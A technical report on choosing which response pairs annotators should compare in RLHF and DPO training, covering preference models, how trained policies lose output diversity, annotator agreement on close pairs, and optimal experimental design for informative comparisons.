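# Choosing which response pairs humans should compare as a model's outputs converge

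## What is being chosen when people compare a model's responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer infers a scoring rule from many thousands of these judgements, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually apply RLHF after training the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text and then fine-tuning it on good example answers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two independent papers from 2011, which replaced numerical rewards with preferences between behaviours.

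Comparisons avoid two problems with marks out of ten. One person's 3 may be another's 5, as *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) points out, and nobody can say in advance how bad something must be to earn a 1. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds that people generally find relative judgements easier and make them more reliably. Comparing is also much less work than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on the answers of several language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The user preferred the second answer, and the training method uses only that preference.

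The drawback is that each label carries at most one bit of information and costs money to collect. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes large, high-quality collections of preferences as expensive and slow to build. A developer therefore has a labelling budget, a fixed number of human comparisons, and must choose which response pairs to use it on.

### One round of training

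In the Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) start each round with 64 prompts from a set of 200,000 that covers writing, coding, mathematics and much else. They then sample sixteen responses to each prompt from the policy, meaning the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The sampler draws each token from the five most likely candidates. If it always took the most likely one, all sixteen responses to a prompt would be the same and there would be nothing to compare.

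This report is about the next step, choosing which two of the sixteen responses to send to the annotator as a response pair. Each prompt's sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, so the 64 prompts offer 7,680 possible comparisons, and the round's budget covers 64 of them.

Each new label updates the reward model, a second model that scores each response to a prompt. The update raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other. The policy then shifts towards responses that the reward model scores highly, and the next 64 prompts go to the new policy. Over many rounds the policy tends to narrow, concentrating on fewer and more similar responses, which leaves less and less to choose from among the sixteen. The annotator in this experiment was itself a program, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, so the results concern simulated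 people.

Developers do not let the policy chase the score without restraint, because the reward model is only an estimate and a policy can drift towards its mistakes. In the standard form that Liu and colleagues set out, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response that the policy produces and $r$ the reward. The second term is a penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed earlier model, usually the one that came out of fine-tuning on examples. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

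### From a gap in quality to a probability

Two good responses may split the annotators evenly, so the scoring rule has to allow for disagreement. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit it to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in 1928 to rate chess players; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt it reads

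$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the reward gap, the difference in true quality between the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When the gap is 0, people choose each response 50% of the time. When it is 1, they choose the better response with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, so more than a quarter of the labels on such a pair will be wrong.

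A statistician can give each chess player a score because the same players appear in many games. Most responses, however, are new. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how the score must therefore become a function of the prompt and the text of the response, so that it extends to responses nobody has compared. As in chess, predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore show only how good a response is relative to others, not whether it is good in absolute terms.

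The older rival goes back to 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the observation that the same person, shown the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions, does not always pick the same one. He supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression of its quality that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever impression is higher at that moment. If the fluctuations follow the normal distribution, then

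$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. With unit noise, $s=1$, a gap of 1 gives 84%. One has to watch the convention. Thurstone gave each specimen a noise of 1, which makes $s=\sqrt{2}$ if the two are independent, and the same gap then gives only 76%.

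| Reward gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, noise of 1 in the difference | Thurstone, noise of 1 in each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 69% | 64% |
| 1 | 73% | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.9% | 98% |

The columns differ mostly because the two models use different units. Bradley-Terry can also be derived from noisy impressions, with a different bell-shaped curve (the Gumbel distribution) in place of the normal one, and its standard form has more noise. Tsukida and Gupta show how to rescale it to the same spread as Thurstone's model with $s=1$. A gap of 1 then gives 86% under Bradley-Terry and 84% under Thurstone. The remaining difference is mainly at large gaps, where Bradley-Terry's logistic curve gives the weaker response a slightly higher chance of being chosen. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about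 equally well.

### Fitting the reward model

To fit the reward model, the developer looks for the parameters that make the collected labels as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other. Over $n$ labelled pairs the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\eta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\eta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\eta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

and training adjusts the parameters $\eta$ to raise it. For Thurstone's model, $\Phi$ takes the place of $\sigma$. Each label enters through a single number, the predicted gap, which is the reward model's current estimate of the reward gap. Suppose the predicted gap is 1. If the annotator agrees with the predicted order, the pair contributes $\log 0.73$, or −0.31; if the annotator disagrees, it contributes −1.31, and the parameters come under much stronger pressure to change.

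Liu and colleagues work through a simple case that shows why the choice of pair matters at all. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer puts out one score. If that layer is linear, the score is $\eta^\top f(x,y)$, where $f(x,y)$ is a list of features that the network computes from the text (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). The predicted gap is then

$$\eta^\top\big[f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l)\big]$$

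and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on differences between features. Whatever two responses have in common cancels. If both are equally polite, the label carries no information about the weight on politeness, and if they agree on every feature the developer has paid for a coin toss. Statisticians have a measure of what a comparison can be expected to add, the Fisher information, and it depends on these differences as well as on how uncertain the outcome is.

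### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the penalised objective above, which has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, and so it is very expensive even to estimate. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

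$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term disappears. What is left, with the policy under training in place of the ideal one, is the implicit margin:

$$m=\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

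Here $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. DPO minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$, which is the same likelihood as before with the reward written in terms of the policy. If $\beta=0.1$ and training has made the preferred response four times as probable as it was under the reference policy and the other half as probable, the implicit margin is $0.1\times\log 8$, about 0.21. The implied probability of that preference is then 55%.

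The implicit margin is a predicted gap, and it can be badly wrong. If training starts from the reference policy, the margin is initially zero for every pair, even when one response is excellent and the other is nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the training gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, the probability that the current policy implicitly gives to the wrong order. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect on it.

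### Before, in rounds, or continuously

The schedule for collecting labels determines which version of the policy writes the responses. Asghari and colleagues define three schedules. In offline collection, the initial policy writes every response. Once all the labels are in, the reward model is fit once and the policy trains against it. Periodic collection updates the policy at intervals. After every 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels, they train a new reward model and a new policy from the original starting points on all the labels gathered so far, and the new policy writes the next responses. Shorter intervals work better but require more training from scratch. Online collection avoids retraining from scratch by making small updates to both models after each batch of 64.

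DPO as originally described is offline. The developer samples pairs of responses from the reference policy, has people label them and trains on the result. In practice, many developers avoid the expense of collecting this data by reusing a public dataset, whose pairs someone else chose.

Generating responses with an up-to-date policy is separate from choosing which of them to compare. The plain online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues draws two of the sixteen responses at random. A variant uses adaptive selection, which means choosing the next comparisons based on the labels already collected. It uses those labels to estimate where the reward model is unsure and picks the pair accordingly. The distinction between random and adaptive selection is not absolute, because earlier labels also affect a random pair once they have shaped the policy that wrote it.

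### The decision, and what it is for

A developer with a budget of $N$ labels must choose $N$ queries, each with a prompt and two responses to it, with repeats allowed. They decide which prompts to use, which two responses to show for each, and how many labels each prompt or pair should get. Liu and colleagues would also choose which annotators to ask, because some are more reliable than others.

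Experiments tend to hold most of these choices fixed. In the following two, the algorithm decides only which two responses to show. Asghari and colleagues go through their prompts in random order, collect one label for each, and leave the selection of prompts to future work. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also collects one comparison per prompt, but draws its candidate responses from 30 language models, which gives 435 possible pairs for each prompt.

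Which pair is best to compare depends on whether the developer wants an accurate reward model or only a better policy. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. The robot can make four moves, and it can ask the person to rate any of four items. Only two routes could turn out to be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the ratings of those two items cannot affect the choice of route, and the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. To learn the person's tastes accurately, it would have to ask about all four.

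Language models show a similar pattern. Melikidze and colleagues built nine datasets with nine selection methods, then trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each. The method called DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model, and assumes the large model's is better without asking anyone. It produced the best policy of the nine, which scored 0.137 above the starting model on average across four benchmarks, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. It also produced the worst reward model, with a gain of 0.100, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. InfoMax, which picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, did about as well as random pairs for the reward model and worse than random pairs for the policy.

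Most of these differences are far larger than the variation the researchers measured between runs, but a language model supplied the labels for the methods that needed them. DeltaQwen's pairs also have more in common than a wide gap in quality. They always come from the same two models, and the researchers blame this lack of variety for the poor reward model. The aims do not always conflict. DeltaUCB, which selects the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible given the reward model's uncertainty, produced the best reward model (a gain of 0.339) and a policy gain of 0.120, not far below DeltaQwen's.

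## Why do a model's responses grow alike, and what does that do to comparisons?

The policy narrows during training for several reasons, and one of them is the training objective itself.

### Why training concentrates the policy

Suppose a developer maximised reward with no penalty for leaving the reference policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the best policy would then put all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The KL penalty prevents it, but at the usual settings only just. Take the exact solution of the penalised objective and divide the probability of one response by that of another. The normalising term cancels, which leaves

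$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

The reward gap is divided by $\beta$ in the exponent, so a smaller $\beta$ means less diversity, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and gives the example of a response that 80% of people prefer to another. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap between the two is $\log 4$, or 1.39, so training at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $4^{10}$, a little over a million. If the reference policy produced both responses equally often, the trained policy produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

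Slocum and colleagues attribute this convergence to the KL penalty, although removing the penalty would make it worse. They argue that a single coefficient, $\beta$, controls both how spread out the policy stays and how close it stays to the reference. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the policy improve therefore also gives up most of the pressure to stay varied.

Slocum and colleagues imagine a person with no strong preference between two synonyms, and argue that the trained policy would use one of them nearly all the time. That depends on how weak the preference is. If the two words are exactly tied, the exponent is zero and they keep the ratio they had under the reference policy, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. But if annotators split 52 to 48, a policy that began by using both words equally often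 ends up using the favoured word 69% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 99.97% of the time at $\beta=0.01$. A fitted reward model seldom gives two responses exactly the same score, and a small error in the score has the same effect as a real difference. In practice, learned policies often collapse onto a few of several solutions that earn equal or nearly equal reward, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

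The labels also tend to make responses more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that annotators tend to favour responses that are more probable under the base model (the model before fine-tuning), even when the alternatives are equally correct. A perfectly estimated reward would still favour conventional answers, so collecting more labels does not remove this bias.

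### Four responses

A small example shows what narrowing does to pairs drawn at random. Suppose that a prompt has four possible responses.

| Response | Reward, relative to D | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Before training, two independent draws give the same response with probability $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.30$. After training, the probability is 0.82. Small differences in reward are enough to cause this increase. The rewards in the table produce the last column at $\beta=0.1$, yet they differ so little that people would pick A over B only 56% of the time and A over C only 58%.

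A developer who collects labels on 64 random pairs would waste about 19 of them on identical responses before training and about 52 afterwards. Nearly all the remaining pairs then include A. Comparisons among B, C and D fall from 22% of draws to under 0.5%, so if the reward model ranks those three in the wrong order, it will hardly ever get a label that corrects it. Drawing sixteen responses and then picking two helps a good deal, because at least two of the sixteen differ 81% of the time.

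### How much models narrow

Real responses of a few hundred words are almost never identical, so researchers have to measure similarity in other ways. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers sampled sixteen answers per prompt from each copy on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the version that reasons before answering (Think) and 0.11 in the version that answers directly (Instruct). The effective number of different answers among the sixteen fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On the same scale, the four-response example goes from 3.6 to 1.5.

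Earlier studies had blamed particular methods. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, found in 2024 that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. The Olmo results suggest that the training data matter at least as much as the method:

| Version | Left after fine-tuning on examples | Left after DPO | Left after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
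| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The percentages are shares of the base model's diversity. Think was trained on the output of only two other models and lost most of its diversity before it was trained on any comparisons. Instruct was trained on a broader mix, and DPO then reduced its diversity by 23 percentage points. A third group of models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% on average. Think's diversity rose slightly in its last stage, which had no KL penalty. The formula above describes the policy after perfect optimisation, and real training may stop well short of that.

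Some of the loss of diversity is welcome, because training removes wrong answers, which differ from one another. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to measure how much of the loss remained among correct answers alone. It was 83% for following formatting instructions and 38% for writing short Python programs.

The wording of the answers, however, often became more varied. When Think wrote stories, a measure of variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) helps explain how both can happen. It measures the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the branching factor was two to five times lower after instruction tuning and RLHF than in the base versions, and at the start of a response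 it fell from 12 to 1.2 in the extreme cases. But even 1.2 choices per token, sustained for 100 tokens, allow about 80 million different texts, so a narrowed policy can still phrase the same answer in many ways.

Similarity scores can mislead when they have no baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended questions. The original work had compared responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, and much of the similarity it found came from answering the same question. Some effect remained under a stricter test. The Olmo comparison avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same prompts before and after training.

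### Near-copies and near-ties

Two kinds of similarity make responses hard to compare, and they call for different treatment. Near-copies say almost the same thing in almost the same way. Near-ties are about equally good but may have little in common. For example, if a model is asked how to get red wine out of a carpet, one response might list four quick steps and another might explain at length why each step works. If annotators split evenly between them, the pair is a near-tie but not a near-copy.

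In DPO, each label moves the policy along the difference between two gradients, one that raises the probability of the preferred response and one that raises the probability of the other. When the two responses are nearly identical, this difference is small whichever one is preferred. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that its size is at most a constant times the distance between the two responses in the model's internal representation, so the update vanishes as they converge.

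The responses in a near-tie can differ greatly, but half the labels favour one and half favour the other. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO has no learning signal if preferred and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution. This is true while the implicit margin is zero, but if the policy wrongly favours the long explanation, the labels for it get less weight than the labels against it, and on balance they push the margin back towards zero. A reward model likewise learns from an even split that brevity is worth about as much as explanation in this case, which it could not learn from any number of labels on near-copies.

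Overlap in wording is an unreliable guide to the reward gap between two responses. Most near-copies have nearly equal rewards, but one wrong digit in the dose of a medicine can make a response dangerous while leaving the text almost unchanged.

Wang and colleagues observed both kinds of convergence in self-rewarding training, where a model scores its own responses and then trains with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. Although these pairs were chosen for contrast, the quality difference within them, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over the rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, and the representations of the two responses grew steadily more alike. The experiment used no human labels, and part of the shrinkage could come from the model getting worse at identifying its best and worst responses.

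### When the policy supplies its own comparisons

In online training, the narrowed policy generates the responses that people compare next. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop mainly for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. It reports similar behaviour for DPO.

Take one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and $\mu_j$ the probability that the sampler draws response $j$ for a comparison. IPO maximises the policy's chance of beating an opponent drawn from $\mu$, less the usual KL penalty. The exact solution is

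$$\pi^*_i\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref},i}\,\exp\Big(\kappa\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j\Big)$$

The sum is response $i$'s average win rate against the sampled opponents. The number $\kappa$ is $1/\beta$, so a large $\kappa$ means a weak penalty. The choice of $\mu$ matters here because a win rate depends on which opponents are sampled. For some other objectives, it would make no difference if Bradley-Terry held exactly and labels were unlimited.

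Chen and colleagues then prove that shifting the sampling towards better responses widens the learned gap between two responses if the better one's advantage shows mainly in comparisons with strong responses. They assume that people's preferences follow a consistent order and do not weaken as responses get further apart in it, which the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both imply.

Suppose an excellent, a good and a hopeless response have rewards of 1, 0 and −4. The excellent and good responses both beat the hopeless one at least 98% of the time, so comparisons with it barely distinguish the two. In comparisons against an excellent or good response, the excellent response's win rate is 23 points higher than the good one's. If the sampler draws all three equally often, the average advantage is 16 points. If it draws the hopeless response only 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the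 advantage rises to 21 points. With $\kappa=10$ and equal reference probabilities, this makes the excellent response 8.1 times as probable as the good one, up from 4.8 times. The good response's advantage over the hopeless one, however, shrinks slightly, from 41 points to 38.

Chen and colleagues prove that the condition holds among the best responses whenever a few of them are much better than the many poor ones and far enough apart from each other. They think this is usually the case, because most possible responses to a prompt are useless.

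A single round sharpens the policy only somewhat. The analysis of many rounds adds two settings. The current policy supplies a share $\lambda$ of the sampled responses, and a fixed source supplies the rest. The reference policy follows the current policy to a degree $\alpha$, where 0 means it never changes and 1 means each round starts from the previous round's result.

| Long-run behaviour | Preferences | Condition |
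|---|---|---|
| Settles on one policy | Any | $\alpha+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\lambda\,\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert<1$ |
| Oscillates | Three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$ | $\alpha^2+\tfrac{1}{3}a^2\kappa^2\lambda^2>1$ |
| Collapses onto the best response | A strict and consistent order | $\alpha=1$ |
| Comes close to collapse | A strict and consistent order | $\alpha<1$ and $\kappa\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ large |

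The double bars denote the spectral norm, a measure of the size of a matrix, taken after subtracting ½ from every entry of $P$. Suppose, for example, that people prefer each response in the cycle to the next 80% of the time, that $\kappa=10$ and that the reference policy stays fixed. If the current policy's share is below about 38%, the first condition guarantees that training settles. If it is above 58%, the balanced policy becomes unstable and training circles around it. Even when training settles, the policy may well end up with nearly all its probability on one response.

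The collapse theorem guarantees very little concentration when almost every response comes from the current policy, because the guarantee also depends on a constant that shrinks with $1-\lambda$. In that case, the evidence for collapse comes from simulation. Chen and colleagues used ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset, to build preferences among sets of four responses. They kept 4,924 sets with a consistent order and 118 with cycles. Raising $\alpha$ or the product $\kappa\lambda$ concentrated the policy in the consistent sets and strengthened the oscillation in the cyclic ones.

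Each policy in these simulations was a list of four probabilities, not a trained language model, and the update used exact preferences rather than noisy labels. The cycles are partly an artefact, because the researchers picked at random which quality (correctness or helpfulness, say) would decide each pair. Collapse therefore seems a more realistic worry than cycles. Cycles still matter because without a consistent order, the sampling can change which response ranks first.

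### Agreement and accuracy on close pairs

Because labels on close pairs are noisier, annotators also disagree about them more often. If two annotators judge a pair independently and each prefers the better response with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Under Bradley-Terry, agreement is 79% at a reward gap of 2, 61% at a gap of 1 and 53% at a gap of 0.5. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between annotators in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic. Bradley-Terry predicts about the same rate if every pair has a gap of 1.1.

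Recent data broken down by strength of preference suggest the same thing, though none of them are very good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own judgements after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same response again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. This difference could easily be chance, because there were only 75 comparisons, 29 of them in the weaker group. The researchers still considered the weaker labels unreliable enough to exclude when testing models.

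Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used far more data, from the public dataset HelpSteer3. They held back one annotator's vote at a time and checked it against the others. It matched in 96.35% of cases where the others' average preference was weak, and in every case where it was moderate or strong. These figures look much too high for human judgement because the test includes only pairs where all the other annotators preferred the same response, which leaves out the contested pairs. The result supports the claim that agreement rises with the strength of preference, but it doesn't show how often annotators agree in general.

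For reward models the clearest breakdown is an old one. When Meta trained the chat versions of its Llama 2 models in 2023, annotators recorded how much better the preferred response was. Meta then tested two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on comparisons held out from training:

| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Helpfulness model correct | Safety model correct |
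|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

In the bottom row, both reward models do little better than guessing. This is partly because "correct" here means agreeing with one annotator, and even a model that used the true rewards would match only 62% of labels at a gap of 0.5.

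Meta also tracked the ratings across weekly batches. As better versions of the chat model became available to write the responses, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as negligibly different or unsure, even though the two responses to each prompt came from different variants of the model. The prompts also seem to have become harder over the same period, which may account for some of the trend. The ratings do not separate responses that are nearly identical from those that differ but are about equally good, so they cannot show how much each contributed to the trend.

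## Which comparison tells the most, according to optimal design?

Optimal design is the branch of statistics for choosing measurements that reveal as much as possible about a model's unknown parameters. Here a measurement is one label on one response pair, and the parameters are the reward model's weights. According to the theory, labeling a pair may waste money either because the responses are too similar or because the annotator's choice is too predictable.

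### The information in one label

Take the linear reward model again, where the score of a response is $\eta^\top f(x,y)$. Write $z=f(x,y_1)-f(x,y_2)$ for the difference between the two responses' features. The reward gap is then $g=\eta^\top z$, and the annotator prefers $y_1$ with probability $p=\sigma(g)$. Let $L$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

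$$L\log p+(1-L)\log(1-p)$$

Its derivative with respect to the gap works out as $L-p$. The gap changes with the weights in proportion to $z$, so the derivative with respect to the weights is $(L-p)\,z$. This vector shows how the label would shift the fitted weights. At the true weights the shifts average out to zero, and the Fisher information is the average of their squares:

$$I(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[(L-p)^2\big]\,zz^\top=p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

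When there are several weights, the "square" of $z$ is the matrix $zz^\top$, which holds the products of every two of its entries.

The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at ¼ when annotators split evenly and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes predictable. The factor $zz^\top$ grows with the square of the difference between the responses. Liu and colleagues give the same formula for reward models.

For Thurstone's model with unit noise in the difference, the same steps give

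$$I(z)=\frac{\varphi(g)^2}{p(1-p)}\,zz^\top,\qquad p=\Phi(g)$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The first factor is again largest at an even split (0.64, in Thurstone's units) and falls as the gap widens.

The total information is the sum of the information from each independent label. With enough labels, the inverse of this total approximates the variance of the fitted weights, so doubling the information per label halves the number of labels needed for a given accuracy.

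### One weight

Suppose the reward depends on a single feature whose true weight is 1. The reward gap then equals $z$, and one label carries information $z^2p(1-p)$ about the weight. The last column of the table shows how many labels on such a pair would reduce the standard error of the weight to 0.1.

| Feature difference $z$ | Better response chosen | Information about the weight | Labels needed |
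|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 | 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.420 | 238 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 228 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.407 | 246 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 602 |

The best pair is far from a tie. Setting the derivative of $z^2p(1-p)$ to zero gives $z\tanh(z/2)=2$, which holds at $z\approx2.40$, where annotators pick the better response 92% of the time. Values of $z$ between 2 and 3 are nearly as good, but a pair with $z=0.1$ needs about 79 times as many labels as one with $z=1$. Thurstone's model gives similar results. Its best difference is about 1.58, where the better response wins 94% of the time, and a pair with $z=0.1$ needs 69 times as many labels as one with $z=1$.

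For example, on a pair with $z=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 implies that 51% of labels favour the better response and a weight of 1.5 implies 54%, so it takes a great many labels to tell the two weights apart. At $z=2.4$, the same weights imply 77% and 97%, which take far fewer labels to distinguish.

These figures assume a large sample. If a developer collected only ten labels on a pair with $z=2.4$, there would be a 42% chance that all ten agreed, and the best-fitting weight would then be infinite. In practice, a penalty on large weights or a prior distribution over the weights keeps the estimate finite.

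### Two weights

With one feature, every near-tie is also a near-copy, because a small gap in score can only come from a small difference in that feature. With two features, a pair can be a near-tie without being a near-copy. Suppose the first feature measures correctness and the second measures how much the response explains. The true weights are 1 and 0, meaning that people care about correctness and on average are indifferent to explanation, but the developer doesn't know this yet.

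Consider two pairs. In the near-copy, the responses differ by 0.1 on both features, so the gap is 0.1. In the other pair, both responses are equally correct but one explains much more, so $z=(0,1)$ and the gap is 0. Annotators split almost evenly on both pairs, yet the information is very different:

$$I_{\text{near-copy}}=0.0025\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I_{\text{different}}=0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

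The bottom right entry is the information about the weight on explanation when the other weight is known, and it is 100 times as large for the pair of different responses as for the near-copy pair. This ratio understates the difference, because the near-copy pair's labels depend only on the sum of the two weights. If annotators preferred the response that was slightly better on both qualities, the developer could not tell which quality led them to prefer it.

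Near-copies are therefore poor queries, but near-ties between different responses can be excellent ones, because the reward model can apply what it learns from them to every other prompt. How informative a pair is depends on the difference in the responses' features rather than their wording. For example, a wrong digit in a dose of medicine makes a pair informative only if it changes $f$ substantially.

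The comparison with the most uncertain outcome can therefore reveal little about the weights, although asking about such comparisons is common advice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that under the standard Bradley-Terry model, one label contains the most information about a pair's own reward gap near a 50–50 split, with a maximum of ¼. However, the developer seldom needs to know one particular pair's gap. A label on the near-copy above reveals slightly more about that pair's gap than a label on a pair with a gap of 1 would reveal about its own, but the near-copy's gap hardly depends on the weights.

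### Choosing a whole set of comparisons

A developer who always bought the single most informative comparison could end up labelling the same kind of pair over and over. With several weights, the set of comparisons has to cover all of them. Let $a_q$ be the share of the labelling budget that goes to pair $q$. The information per label is then

$$M(a,\eta)=\sum_q a_q\,p_q(1-p_q)\,z_qz_q^\top$$

This is a matrix, so the developer needs a criterion to compare one with another, and two are standard. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $M$, which minimises the volume of the confidence region around the fitted weights. A G-optimal design minimises $\max_q z_q^\top M^{-1}z_q$, the largest variance of the predicted gap across all pairs.

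Suppose the true weights are again 1 and 0, and three pairs are available: $(2.4,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the near-copy $(0.1,0.1)$. If all the labels go to $(2.4,0)$, the most informative pair on its own, the determinant is zero because those labels give no information about the second weight. The D-optimal design gives half the labels to $(2.4,0)$, half to $(0,1)$ and none to the near-copy.

There is a simple test for whether a design like this is the best. According to a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, a design is D-optimal exactly when

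$$p_q(1-p_q)\,z_q^\top M^{-1}z_q\le d$$

for every available pair, where $d$ is the number of weights. Here $d$ is 2. The two pairs in use score exactly 2 and the near-copy scores 0.03, so moving any labels to it would make the design worse.

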